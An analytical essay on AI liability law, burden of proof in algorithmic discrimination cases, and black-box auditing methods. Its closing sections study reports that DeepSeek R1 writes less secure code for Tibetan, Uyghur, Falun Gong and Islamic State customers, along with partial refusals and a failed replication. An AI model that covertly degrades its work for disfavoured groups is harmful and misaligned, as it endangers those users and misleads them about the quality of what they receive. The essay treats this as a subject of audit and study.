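Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the rules into national law, and many will miss the deadline. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

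Germany's parliament has since passed the new law, in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria's government had not even sent a bill to parliament by December 4, as Januschewsky (2026) pointed out in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Someone harmed in a country that is late would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows, or try to sue the state for the delay.

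National laws may also differ on points that matter for AI. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" condition. The EU law generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, so courts may have to decide whether the less demanding condition is allowed.

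### Discrimination does not count as damage

Under the EU law, only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The law excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for any professional purpose. A company in Tibet that received insecure code could not claim compensation under it.

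The preamble also states that discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses should not by themselves lead to liability. A person can still seek compensation for them under other laws, but she then has to rely on whatever help those laws provide instead of the presumptions and disclosure rules described above.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have filled part of this gap. It would have covered fault-based claims for any damage that national law recognized. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. When the Commission announced the proposal, it gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example of a harm that would become easier to compensate.

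The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament the following October, in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But that act mainly regulates companies, and a rejected job applicant needs a way to obtain compensation.

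### Are AI models products in American law?

No similar statute settles the question in the United States, so courts decide it. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot could not be a product because software is not a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

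Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents it as part of a trend in which courts look at how software works and was designed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the product question as still open and notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq's reading seems safer, because one trial judge's ruling on whether a case may proceed does not bind other courts.

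The next answers may come from California, where one court is handling several lawsuits against OpenAI. In one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued after his suicide. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and product liability traditionally does not apply to services. An article in the National Law Review predicts that the issue will reach appeals courts before the end of the decade. Other claims depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. In a Florida case over a university shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

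Free speech is another possible defense. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, which would defeat most such claims. The argument looks weaker for R1's code, which harms people by running on a computer rather than by persuading anyone. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) supports this distinction. Two people who had relied on a mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software which fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be one. A claimant should therefore describe the defect as a fault in how R1 works, such as its sensitivity to the customer's ethnicity, and not as bad writing.

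Even if a model is a product, the economic loss rule limits what a claimant can recover. Under this rule, product liability covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, along with any resulting financial losses, but not financial loss alone. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines damaged only themselves, and the companies operating the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court ruled against them, reasoning that a product's failure to meet a buyer's expectations is a matter for contract law. States apply the rule with various exceptions, but a business that has to rewrite insecure code would usually have to sue under a contract or warranty, if it has one.

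### Deleted files and a rejected application

Suppose a Tibetan woman in Munich keeps her family photographs in an app for Tibetans abroad. A German company built the app in 2027 with a coding tool based on R1, and told the tool who the customers were. The tool wrote an administrator's panel with no login check, and the company did not notice. An attacker finds the panel and deletes her photographs, which have no backup.

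Her claim against the app's maker fits the new EU law well:

1. The app is a product, and the company that developed it is its manufacturer.
2. The open panel makes the app less safe than the public has a right to expect, and an expert can confirm this by looking at the app.
3. The attacker used the panel to delete private data, which is a kind of damage the law covers.
4. The attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability, because the preamble deals specifically with outsiders who exploit a security weakness.

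She does not need to know why R1 left out the login check, or whether it would have done the same for a football club. The company is liable even if one of its own programmers made the mistake. But her award might be small. It would cover the cost of recovering or restoring the photographs, and their sentimental value only if German law allows it.

A claim against DeepSeek would be much harder. R1 reached the market before the new law applied, DeepSeek might rely on the open-source exemption, and the source code exclusion could also be an obstacle. It would also matter whether R1 left out the check or a programmer removed it later. How the companies would share the cost is a separate problem.

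Small changes to the facts could defeat the claim. If the attacker had copied the photographs without deleting them, she would have to rely on data protection law, because the preamble distinguishes a leak from the destruction of data. If she also used the photographs for her work, she could not recover for them under the product liability rules. In the United States, she would first have to persuade a court that the app is a product. The economic loss rule might then bar her claim, since American courts disagree about whether computer data count as property.

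Suppose the same woman applies for a job, and a screening model gives her a lower score because of her Tibetan name. She loses the chance of a salary, but nobody has injured her or damaged her property. The EU law covers neither the discrimination nor the financial loss. It also defines a defect by a product's safety, not its fitness for use, so an unfair score may not even be a defect.

She might have a claim if the rejection caused a medically recognized illness. She could then seek compensation for treatment and for income lost through the illness, but not for the job's salary. She would still struggle to prove that the software was unsafe and that one rejection had made her ill. The result would probably be the same under American law, because the economic loss rule bars recovery of lost wages that do not follow from physical injury or property damage.

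## Who must prove what when only the developer can see inside

The presumptions in product liability law do not help a rejected job applicant, so she has to rely on discrimination law. She may not know how a model scored her application, or even whether the employer used one. Twenty-six Meta employees faced this problem in July 2026, when they asked a federal court in California to block their layoffs.

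Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. The employees alleged that it chose whom to lay off with the help of internal AI tools, including a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. They said that Meta kept the tools running while people were on medical or family leave, which lowered their scores, according to Carrier Management (2026). A court in Bologna ruled against a similar system in 2020, but in that case the court knew what the system measured. It found that Deliveroo's ranking of riders indirectly discriminated against those who went on strike, because it marked them down for missing a booked session without considering the reason.

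Meta responded with a declaration from one of its directors, who stated that business leaders had made the selections using neutral criteria such as past performance ratings, tenure and location, and that AI had made none of them (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Judge William Orrick found that the case raised "serious questions" but that the employees had not shown they were likely to win. He wrote that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that Orrick considered himself bound to take Meta at its word because the employees had no evidence to rebut it.

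Orrick ruled only on an emergency order, which he denied mainly because money could later make up for most of the harm. He did not decide whether Meta had discriminated. A declaration that people made the decisions also does not show what information they used, though Meta separately denied choosing anyone because of their AI usage.

### Producing evidence and persuading the court

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and the party that has it loses if the court is still unsure after hearing all the evidence. In most civil cases, that party must show that its version is more likely than not.

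Moving the burden of persuasion matters more in practice than in theory, where it changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. This is because missing evidence hurts whoever has the burden. If a developer kept no record of how it trained a model, the gap helps the developer when the claimant has the burden, but hurts the developer once the burden moves to it.

### Where the American steps stall

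Percy Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a layoff and protested against the company's treatment of Black workers. When it advertised for mechanics, he applied and it turned him down, citing his part in an illegal protest that blocked roads to its plant. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases:

1. The claimant shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that it kept looking for people with her qualifications.
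2. The employer gives a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason.
3. The claimant shows that the reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

The second step shifts only the burden of production to the employer. *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) requires the employer to give a clear and reasonably specific reason, but not to prove that it was the true one. The claimant has the burden of persuasion throughout. Under *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a court that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer discrimination but does not have to.

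Suppose a hiring tool built on R1 rejects a qualified Uyghur applicant, and the employer keeps looking for candidates. She can easily complete the first step. If the employer then says only that it doesn't know why the tool rejected her, it has given no reason, and under *Burdine* it loses if the court believes her initial evidence.

A well-advised employer would give a different, equally honest answer: "The model scored her 41, and we interview only people who score above 60." This reason is specific and doesn't mention ethnicity. If the court accepts it, the applicant has to show that it is a pretext, but her score really was 41 and the employer really did rely on it. She would have to prove that her ethnicity lowered the score, which is the question the three steps were supposed to help her answer. Even then, the employer could say that it had no discriminatory intent.

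She could argue that a bare score is not a reason. In *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), a case about a trucking company, not artificial intelligence, a federal appeals court said that an employer relying on a personal impression might need to say more than "I did not like his appearance," for example that the applicant's hair was uncombed. By the same logic, an employer should have to say what in the application produced the 41. The counterargument is that employers have long used test scores without explaining each answer, and a court could easily treat a model's score the same way.

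The applicant can also prove intent without the three steps, by presenting all her evidence at once. A well-designed paired test would be more useful to her than any argument about pretext, but she needs access to the tool to run one.

### Europe moves the burden of persuasion

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with an opaque pay system long before AI made hiring decisions. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added supplements for qualities such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees saw only the total, so they could not tell how the company had applied each criterion. Their union produced figures for 157 workers showing that men earned 6.85% more than women on average.

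In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that an employer must prove that its pay system does not discriminate when the system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. She does not have to say which pay supplement caused the gap. The Court reasoned that the employer would then have to explain how it applied its criteria, and so make the system transparent.

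EU equality directives now contain a general version of this rule. A claimant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred, and the respondent must then prove that it did not. This moves the burden of persuasion, so an employer that can only report a score of 41 would lose once a presumption arose. Under a 2023 directive on equal pay, an employer that has ignored its duties to disclose pay information must prove that it did not discriminate even if the worker has shown nothing else, unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional.

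In most European cases, the difficulty is establishing a presumption of discrimination. *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates* argues that machine learning prevents claimants from making this initial showing in direct discrimination claims. In indirect discrimination claims, it places the main difficulty after the burden of proof has shifted to the respondent, who can then use doubts about causation almost as a defense. Kelly-Lyth is more optimistic, calling existing European law "remarkably robust", and would reinforce it rather than reform it. The two views are partly compatible, because the law can have a strong rule on rebuttal that does little for claimants who cannot establish the presumption.

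*Meister v. Speech Design* (2012) shows that an employer's refusal to disclose information may do little to help a claimant prove discrimination. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice for the same software job in Germany. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired anyone or on what criteria. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to give any access to it could count toward a presumption of discrimination, along with other facts such as her undisputed qualifications. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Labor Court still ruled against her.

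### Section 136 and its limits

In Great Britain, under section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, if there are facts from which a court could decide, in the absence of any other explanation, that discrimination occurred, the court must find that it did unless the defendant shows otherwise. The section looks well suited to AI because a defendant who can't say why a model behaved as it did has little explanation to offer.

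British courts, however, require solid evidence before they apply it. In *Madarassy v. Nomura* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in race or sex plus a difference in treatment is not enough, because it shows only that discrimination was possible. In *Royal Mail v. Efobi* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 technical and managerial jobs at the company. Royal Mail did not call anyone who had rejected him to testify. The Supreme Court held that he still had to prove the initial facts on the balance of probabilities, and that the tribunal did not have to hold this against the company. He had no evidence about who had got the jobs, and someone rejected by a model would often lack such evidence too.

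Claimants in Britain could once send the employer a statutory questionnaire, and a tribunal could draw conclusions from evasive answers or silence. Parliament abolished the procedure in 2014.

The Dutch Administrative High Court was much stricter about an opaque risk model that a local authority had used to choose addresses for home visits to people receiving benefits. One recipient suspected discrimination. The court found that nobody could check how the model selected addresses, so it could not dismiss his suspicion and ruled the visits unlawful. *Efobi* and this case differ on who loses when evidence is missing, though a public authority that enters people's homes has more to justify than an employer filling a vacancy.

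### Robin Pocornie's exams

The fullest example of the burden of proof shifting to the defendant in an AI case, and of the defendant meeting it, is also Dutch. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, took her exams at home during the 2020–21 academic year. The university used Proctorio's software to prevent cheating. Before each exam, the software checked through the webcam that it could detect a face. Pocornie said it often failed to find hers and gave messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". It also removed her from an exam several times, and she had to log in again. She got in by shining a lamp on her face.

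The university denied discrimination, and she took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are influential but not binding. In December 2022 the Institute found enough evidence for a presumption of discrimination, the first time anyone had established one over an algorithm. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains the Institute's reasoning. Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, and the Court of Justice allows people in that position to rely on more general data. She could therefore cite academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on dark skin. Both sides also agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble.

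The university already had two pieces of evidence, and the Institute found both inadequate. One was a study that Proctorio had commissioned but not published, so nobody could check it. The other was the university's login data, which did not compare Pocornie with other students well enough. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

In October 2023 the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. The university had shown that she did not have more trouble logging in than other students, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023). The Institute attributed the problems she did have to an unstable internet connection or to her glasses. According to Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, she took 15 exams and passed the check within a minute in all but one, when it took two minutes.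 Proctorio says that she and a support agent worked out in a chat that time that her glasses were the problem, and that she passed after adjusting or removing them.

The university therefore won with ordinary records, without having to explain how the algorithm worked. This answers the common complaint that no company could ever prove that its model did not discriminate. But the evidence has weaknesses. A student who has learned to set up a lamp before every exam will log in quickly, so normal login times do not show that the software worked normally for her. Comparing her times with everyone else's also does not show whether dark-skinned students as a group took longer. And if the software handles glasses better on lighter faces, a failure caused by glasses can also be partly due to skin tone.

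One of the university's own professors had written its statistical report. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom analyzed the report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, and argued that it did not prove the software was fair (*Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023). The group also criticized the Institute for judging her case in isolation. The Institute said the same software could discriminate in a different situation.

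It also excused the university for not testing the software in advance, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information. The university lost on one point, its handling of her complaint, which took seven months. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the Institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination. The university apologized.

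Meta did worse before the same Institute in February 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Kgomosotho, 2025) reports that in the Netherlands, Facebook showed an advertisement for a mechanic to an audience that was 96% male, and advertisements for secretarial jobs to audiences that were 85% to 97% female. These figures created a presumption that Meta failed to rebut. According to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025), the Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. Because the claim concerned the whole audience, Meta could not have answered it with records about one user. A claimant who has group data should therefore challenge the system as well as her own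 result.

### Getting at the evidence

American claimants get less help from the rule on burden of proof, but they have a stronger right to evidence. In discovery, they can demand documents, question a company representative under oath, and ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information. A claimant could therefore ask to have an expert run a paired test on the employer's system. A judge can limit requests that would cost too much for what they would reveal, but must also consider which side has better access to the information. The judge can also restrict who sees trade secrets.

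Judges often delay discovery until they have decided whether a claimant's complaint is plausible, so she may have to defend it without access to the developer's evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Swierkiewicz v. Sorema* (2002) that the complaint does not have to satisfy the first *McDonnell Douglas* step. It still needs some facts, which a published test of the same model could supply.

The developer may also not be a party to the case, or may be in another country. A claimant can subpoena an American developer that she hasn't sued. Getting evidence from DeepSeek would be harder, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China unless the government approves.

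In Europe, data protection law offers another route. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. Working that out is essentially a paired test on one person, which a company can run without understanding how the model works internally.

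A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exclude all trade secrets. But the right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An employer that says people made the decision, as Meta did, may fall outside it. An organization that received bad code from R1 would also fall outside it, because the right belongs to individuals.

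Many American workers cannot take their claims to court. Meta's employees had signed agreements to settle disputes by arbitration, a private process in which each person normally brings a separate case. They could go to court only because the agreements had an exception for temporary orders. At a hearing in August, Judge Orrick said he was unlikely to grant a longer-lasting order and pointed out that the employees could seek an independent audit of the layoffs in arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

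An audit would help, but arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for employees in other cases, told Wiessner that someone who proves a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Twenty-six people might each have to prove that the same software discriminates, while Meta's lawyers would learn from every case.

### Keeping the model that made the decision

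Evidence about AI disappears easily. A supplier may replace a model every few months, and a test on the new version may not show how the old one behaved. A claimant should write to both the deployer and the developer as early as possible and list the evidence each needs to keep.

| Record | What it could show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The model version, including its weights | Whether the difference appears again in a test | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
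| System prompt, filters and score cutoffs | Whether the deployer gave a directive | The deployer |
| Each person's application and result | Which groups did worse, and by how much | The deployer |
| Training data and instructions to graders | Whether the data were skewed or singled out a group | The developer |
| Internal tests and messages about them | What each company knew, and when | Both |

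In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Separate federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for a year or, if someone files a charge, until the case ends. Employees suing Meta asked the court to order the company to preserve all its data, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

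If a party loses evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party. A well-known example is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination case in which UBS employees deleted emails after the bank's lawyers told them to keep everything. In 2004 the judge decided to tell the jury that it could assume the emails were unfavorable to UBS, and the jury later awarded Laura Zubulake about $29 million.

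Since 2015, federal courts have been able to draw an adverse inference from lost electronic records only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. If a company was merely careless, the judge can only repair the damage, for example by letting the claimant tell the jury about the loss. A developer that retires an old model on schedule will usually escape an adverse inference unless it had already received a letter asking it to keep that version. The rule also covers only records that once existed, so if a company never tested its model for bias, a court cannot assume that the tests would have gone badly.

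### The case for moving the burden

Some American claimants would be better off under something like the European rule. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The company has access to evidence that the claimant cannot get.
2. The company can test the model more cheaply.
3. Companies will test more and keep better records if missing evidence counts against them.
4. When evidence is missing, the loss should fall on the party that could have provided it.

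It would follow that once a claimant shows a real difference between groups, the company should have to prove that it did not discriminate.

The first premise is true of training data, system prompts and internal tests. It is less true of R1's behavior, which anyone can study because the weights are public. Even with more access, DeepSeek may be as puzzled by the insecure code as CrowdStrike is. American law also doesn't always shift the burden to the party with better access. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son. The district knew more, but the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion with the parents, partly because the law already gave them a right to see records and get an independent assessment.

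The cost of testing is a clearer reason to shift the burden of proof away from claimants. A developer can test once for all its customers, and an employer once for all its applicants. If the burden stays with claimants, each of them has to pay an expert to answer the same question.

The premise about incentives is a prediction. The adverse inference rule gives it some support, since a company currently risks less by never testing than by testing and losing the results. But a company that bears the burden of proof might commission tests designed for its system to pass. The last premise is a value judgment, and most objections are really about whether it is fair.

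**Proving a negative.** Critics say that no company can prove the absence of discrimination in a system nobody fully understands. Pocornie's university managed it for one person. For a whole group, a court could set a margin and ask the company to show that any gap is smaller. Suppose the court allows 2 percentage points and about 20% of a model's programs have flaws. The company would need the margin of error to fit inside the limit:

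1.96 × √[2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n] ≤ 0.02

Here n is the number of independent answers for each group, which is about 3,100 if the test finds no gap at all. A developer can collect that many, but it would be a lot to ask of a small business.

A developer may fear that defending itself will reveal trade secrets to competitors. Courts already handle this by limiting who sees the evidence, and most of what they need first is not very secret. Paired test results, for example, show how a model treats people but not how the developer built it. The objection is stronger for training data, which a court should request only when other evidence does not settle the question.

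Some companies that did nothing wrong would lose their cases because they could not prove their innocence. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a hiring model, and 100 of the models discriminate. Claimants test them all with a method that catches 80% of the discriminatory models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. They would flag 80 discriminatory models and 45 that do not discriminate, so 36% of the 125 companies that had to defend themselves would be innocent. Most of those 45 could clear themselves with a larger test, because a gap that arose by chance tends to shrink as the sample grows, but a company could not run that test if its supplier had retired the model.

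This is a good reason to require strong initial evidence, with a proper baseline and a correction for the number of comparisons, before moving the burden of persuasion. General research on similar systems, which helped Pocornie, seems too weak on its own. Moving only the burden of production is easier to justify, because an innocent company then has to hand over records and test results but doesn't lose just because the cause remains unknown. Orrick did this on a small scale when he ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected four employees whose visas it sponsored.

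A company that deploys an AI system may know no more about it than the person claiming discrimination. A restaurant that buys hiring software, for example, cannot inspect its weights or training data. Courts and equality bodies have disagreed about how much this should matter. In *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020), the maker of a face recognition system would not give the police details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The English Court of Appeal found this understandable but held that the police had still failed in their own duty to check for bias. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, use the case to ask whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm. Private companies in Britain do not generally have the same duty to check for bias. The Dutch Institute, by contrast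 with the Court of Appeal, accepted VU Amsterdam's reliance on its supplier.

The Institute was less forgiving when a company already suspected a problem. In 2023, the company behind the dating app Breeze told the Institute that its algorithm probably showed dark-skinned users less often, and that the company did not know exactly how the algorithm calculated people's chances of a match. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the Institute told Breeze to prevent the effect anyway, because the company had offered no justification for it.

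The fairest answer is probably to make each company account for what it controls. The restaurant would have to produce its settings, its cutoff and its applicants' results, while the developer would answer for the training. The restaurant can protect itself before it buys by running a small paired test and requiring the supplier to keep old versions and share its own test results.

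## Testing the explanations from outside the model

The small paired test that a restaurant could run before buying hiring software can also help an investigator find out why a model treats groups differently. An outside auditor often has only query access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers. The auditor can work out how the model would behave under each possible cause, then test it with prompts where those behaviors would differ. This is especially useful for DeepSeek, whose records a foreign court may never get.

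### What each cause predicts

In the table below, "skewed data" means that the training data contained less code, or worse code, connected with a group. Hostile text about a group could also lead to bad code, but only if the model generalized from that text to programming. That case would be a mixture of skewed data and model inference.

| | Directive | Skewed data | Model inference |
|---|---|---|---|
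| Groups that get worse code | Those that the author of the directive opposes | Those with little or poor code in the data | Those that the model associates with something bad, whoever opposes them |
| Effect of the prompt's language | Small, unless the training covered only some languages | Possibly large, if code from one language community is worse | Possibly large, if text in one language is more hostile |
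| Other models with the same problem | Those under the same directive | Unrelated models that learned from the same public code | Those with similar political training |

Comparing groups is the most useful of these tests, provided the auditor picks groups that separate political sensitivity from data quality. Taiwan is politically sensitive in China but has a large technology industry, so the training data should include plenty of good Taiwanese code. Nepal is less sensitive and has a much smaller industry. If R1 writes worse code for Tibet and Taiwan but not for Nepal, politics is the more likely explanation. If it writes worse code for Tibet and Nepal but not for Taiwan, skewed data is more likely. According to the Washington Post article reproduced on Slashdot, control software for Taiwan was "somewhat more apt" to be poor, as it was for Tibet and Falun Gong. This is slight evidence against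 skewed data, although the article gives no rates for any of the three.

The same comparison would not distinguish a directive from model inference. Loyalty training could teach a model which groups Beijing opposes, and any resulting bias would affect the same groups as an order to sabotage them. An auditor could learn more by writing a prompt that places the customer in a made-up province rebelling against a made-up government. No training example or order can mention that province, so worse code would mean that the model had generalized, either from its other data or from a broad order about rebels.

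The prompt's language is a weaker clue, because a difference between languages could come from the data or from the model's guess about its audience. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in February 2026, compared how models answered 145 political questions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that every model in that study refused more often in Chinese than in English, whichever country it came from. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China when he asked in Simplified Chinese. He suspected that they were using the language to guess what the user wanted to hear. Some models gave more favorable answers when he told them they were working for a company in mainland China instead of one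 in the US. CrowdStrike used only English prompts, and Booz Allen tested Mandarin too but has published findings only for English, so neither study shows how language affects the security of code.

Related models can help test whether a government directive caused the behavior, because an order to the whole industry should affect more than one company. But companies may carry out the same order differently. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the Chinese models' refusal rates for questions in Chinese ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, with DeepSeek at about 36%. Models from outside China had rates below 3%. A weak effect in another Chinese model would therefore not rule out a common order.

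### When any unusual detail lowers quality

The cause may be distraction rather than politics, since an irrelevant detail about any customer might distract a model and make its code worse. One commenter on Slashdot suggested that naming the Monty Python film crew as the customer for a to-do list app might worsen the code as much as naming Falun Gong, because the model would waste some of its reasoning on whether the customer mattered.

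*The Language of Security* (2026) split coding prompts into grammatical parts and removed one part at a time. Some of these small changes significantly affected how often open models wrote insecure code.

Details about people have less consistent effects. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo et al., 2026) described the programmer to two models in 18 ways, varying nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a neutral prompt, the share of problems Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B solved more with every description. Security flaws followed no systematic pattern. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron et al., 2026) ran more than 30 million programs from seven Western models that had been given identities from 112 countries, among other personas. Country seemed to matter most in the raw results, but the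 typical effect disappeared after the researchers allowed for chance. This second study didn't measure security, and neither study included R1. Still, the results make it hard to argue that any extra detail makes a model's code worse.

The milder flaws in R1's football fan club websites are more direct evidence against this explanation, because they show that having a named customer was not enough to cause the severe flaws in the Uyghur ones. But CrowdStrike put several politically sensitive details into the Uyghur prompt at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. CrowdStrike reports that 35% of the Uyghur websites protected passwords badly or not at all, but gives no matching figure for the fan club websites.

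A football club is also an ordinary customer. A better control would be as unusual and serious as the Uyghur prompt but uncontroversial in China, such as a community center for Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq that the Islamic State persecuted. If R1 wrote secure code for the Yazidi center, neither an unfamiliar name nor a history of persecution would explain the Uyghur result.

The auditor should describe each group in several ways. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* reports that one of Google's Gemma models refused 28.73% of requests when told to answer as a "black person", but only 3.00% as an "african-american person". A test that used only one of these phrases would have been very misleading.

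### What the DeepSeek results suggest

The highest published flaw rate for R1, 42.1%, is for control systems run by the Islamic State. An order meant to serve Beijing's disputes would more likely have produced the highest rate for Tibet or Falun Gong. A model that had learned to associate hated groups with bad output would do worst for a group that almost everyone condemns, as R1 did in the published figures. Skewed training data also fits poorly, because there is probably little public code for industrial control systems that names the Islamic State as the customer.

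I think this is real but weak evidence for model inference. Tom's Hardware notes that China bans both the Islamic State and Falun Gong, so an order to hinder banned organizations would cover both. Ordinary safety training could also be the cause, since a developer anywhere might train a model not to help terrorists, and R1 refused 61% of the Islamic State requests. Some of the insecure programs may be partial refusals, in which R1 answered, but poorly. Western models can't provide a comparison because they refused these requests.

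CrowdStrike found that the smaller, Llama-based version of R1 was often even more biased. Llama had not learned from DeepSeek's original collection of text and code, so if it was unbiased beforehand, it must have acquired the bias when DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers. That would point to later training as the source.

This inference holds for the smaller model but is weaker for R1 itself. R1 could have learned to write poor code for Tibet from its original data and then passed the habit on through its answers. Llama may also have had the bias already, because Meta trained it on public code too. Sending the same prompts to the original Llama would test this. CrowdStrike tested an unnamed Western model of the same size but published only that model's baseline flaw rate. A smaller model may also be easier to distract, so the unusual-detail explanation would predict a stronger effect.

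R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers. This is some evidence against the theory that China ordered sabotage of its rivals, unless the order covered only separatists and banned groups. It fits fairly well with the theory that skewed training data caused the insecure code.

### Replications and newer models

The one detailed attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's experiment failed. A researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches, none of which showed a noticeable difference:

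- Two of CrowdStrike's sensitive phrases and a control, on 20 tasks with five answers each, graded by a model from 1 to 5
- The same comparison with a simpler yes-or-no question about a specific flaw
- Programming problems that tested whether R1's code worked, without looking at security
- 282 prompts from an existing security benchmark, graded by a program that scans code for known flaws.

Some of the working-code problems described the user's employer as a company that existed to promote Falun Gong's ideology. R1 solved these normally and refused only when the prompt also mentioned a "Falun Gong terrorist group". CrowdStrike's shorter phrase had produced refusals 45% of the time, so the refusals also seem to depend on wording.

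The failure should lower confidence in CrowdStrike's result, but not by much. With 100 answers for each phrase, a test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% less than 30% of the time. The researcher's grader also judged 85% of R1's code vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for an increase. The researcher had no background in security and had to guess at details that CrowdStrike left out.

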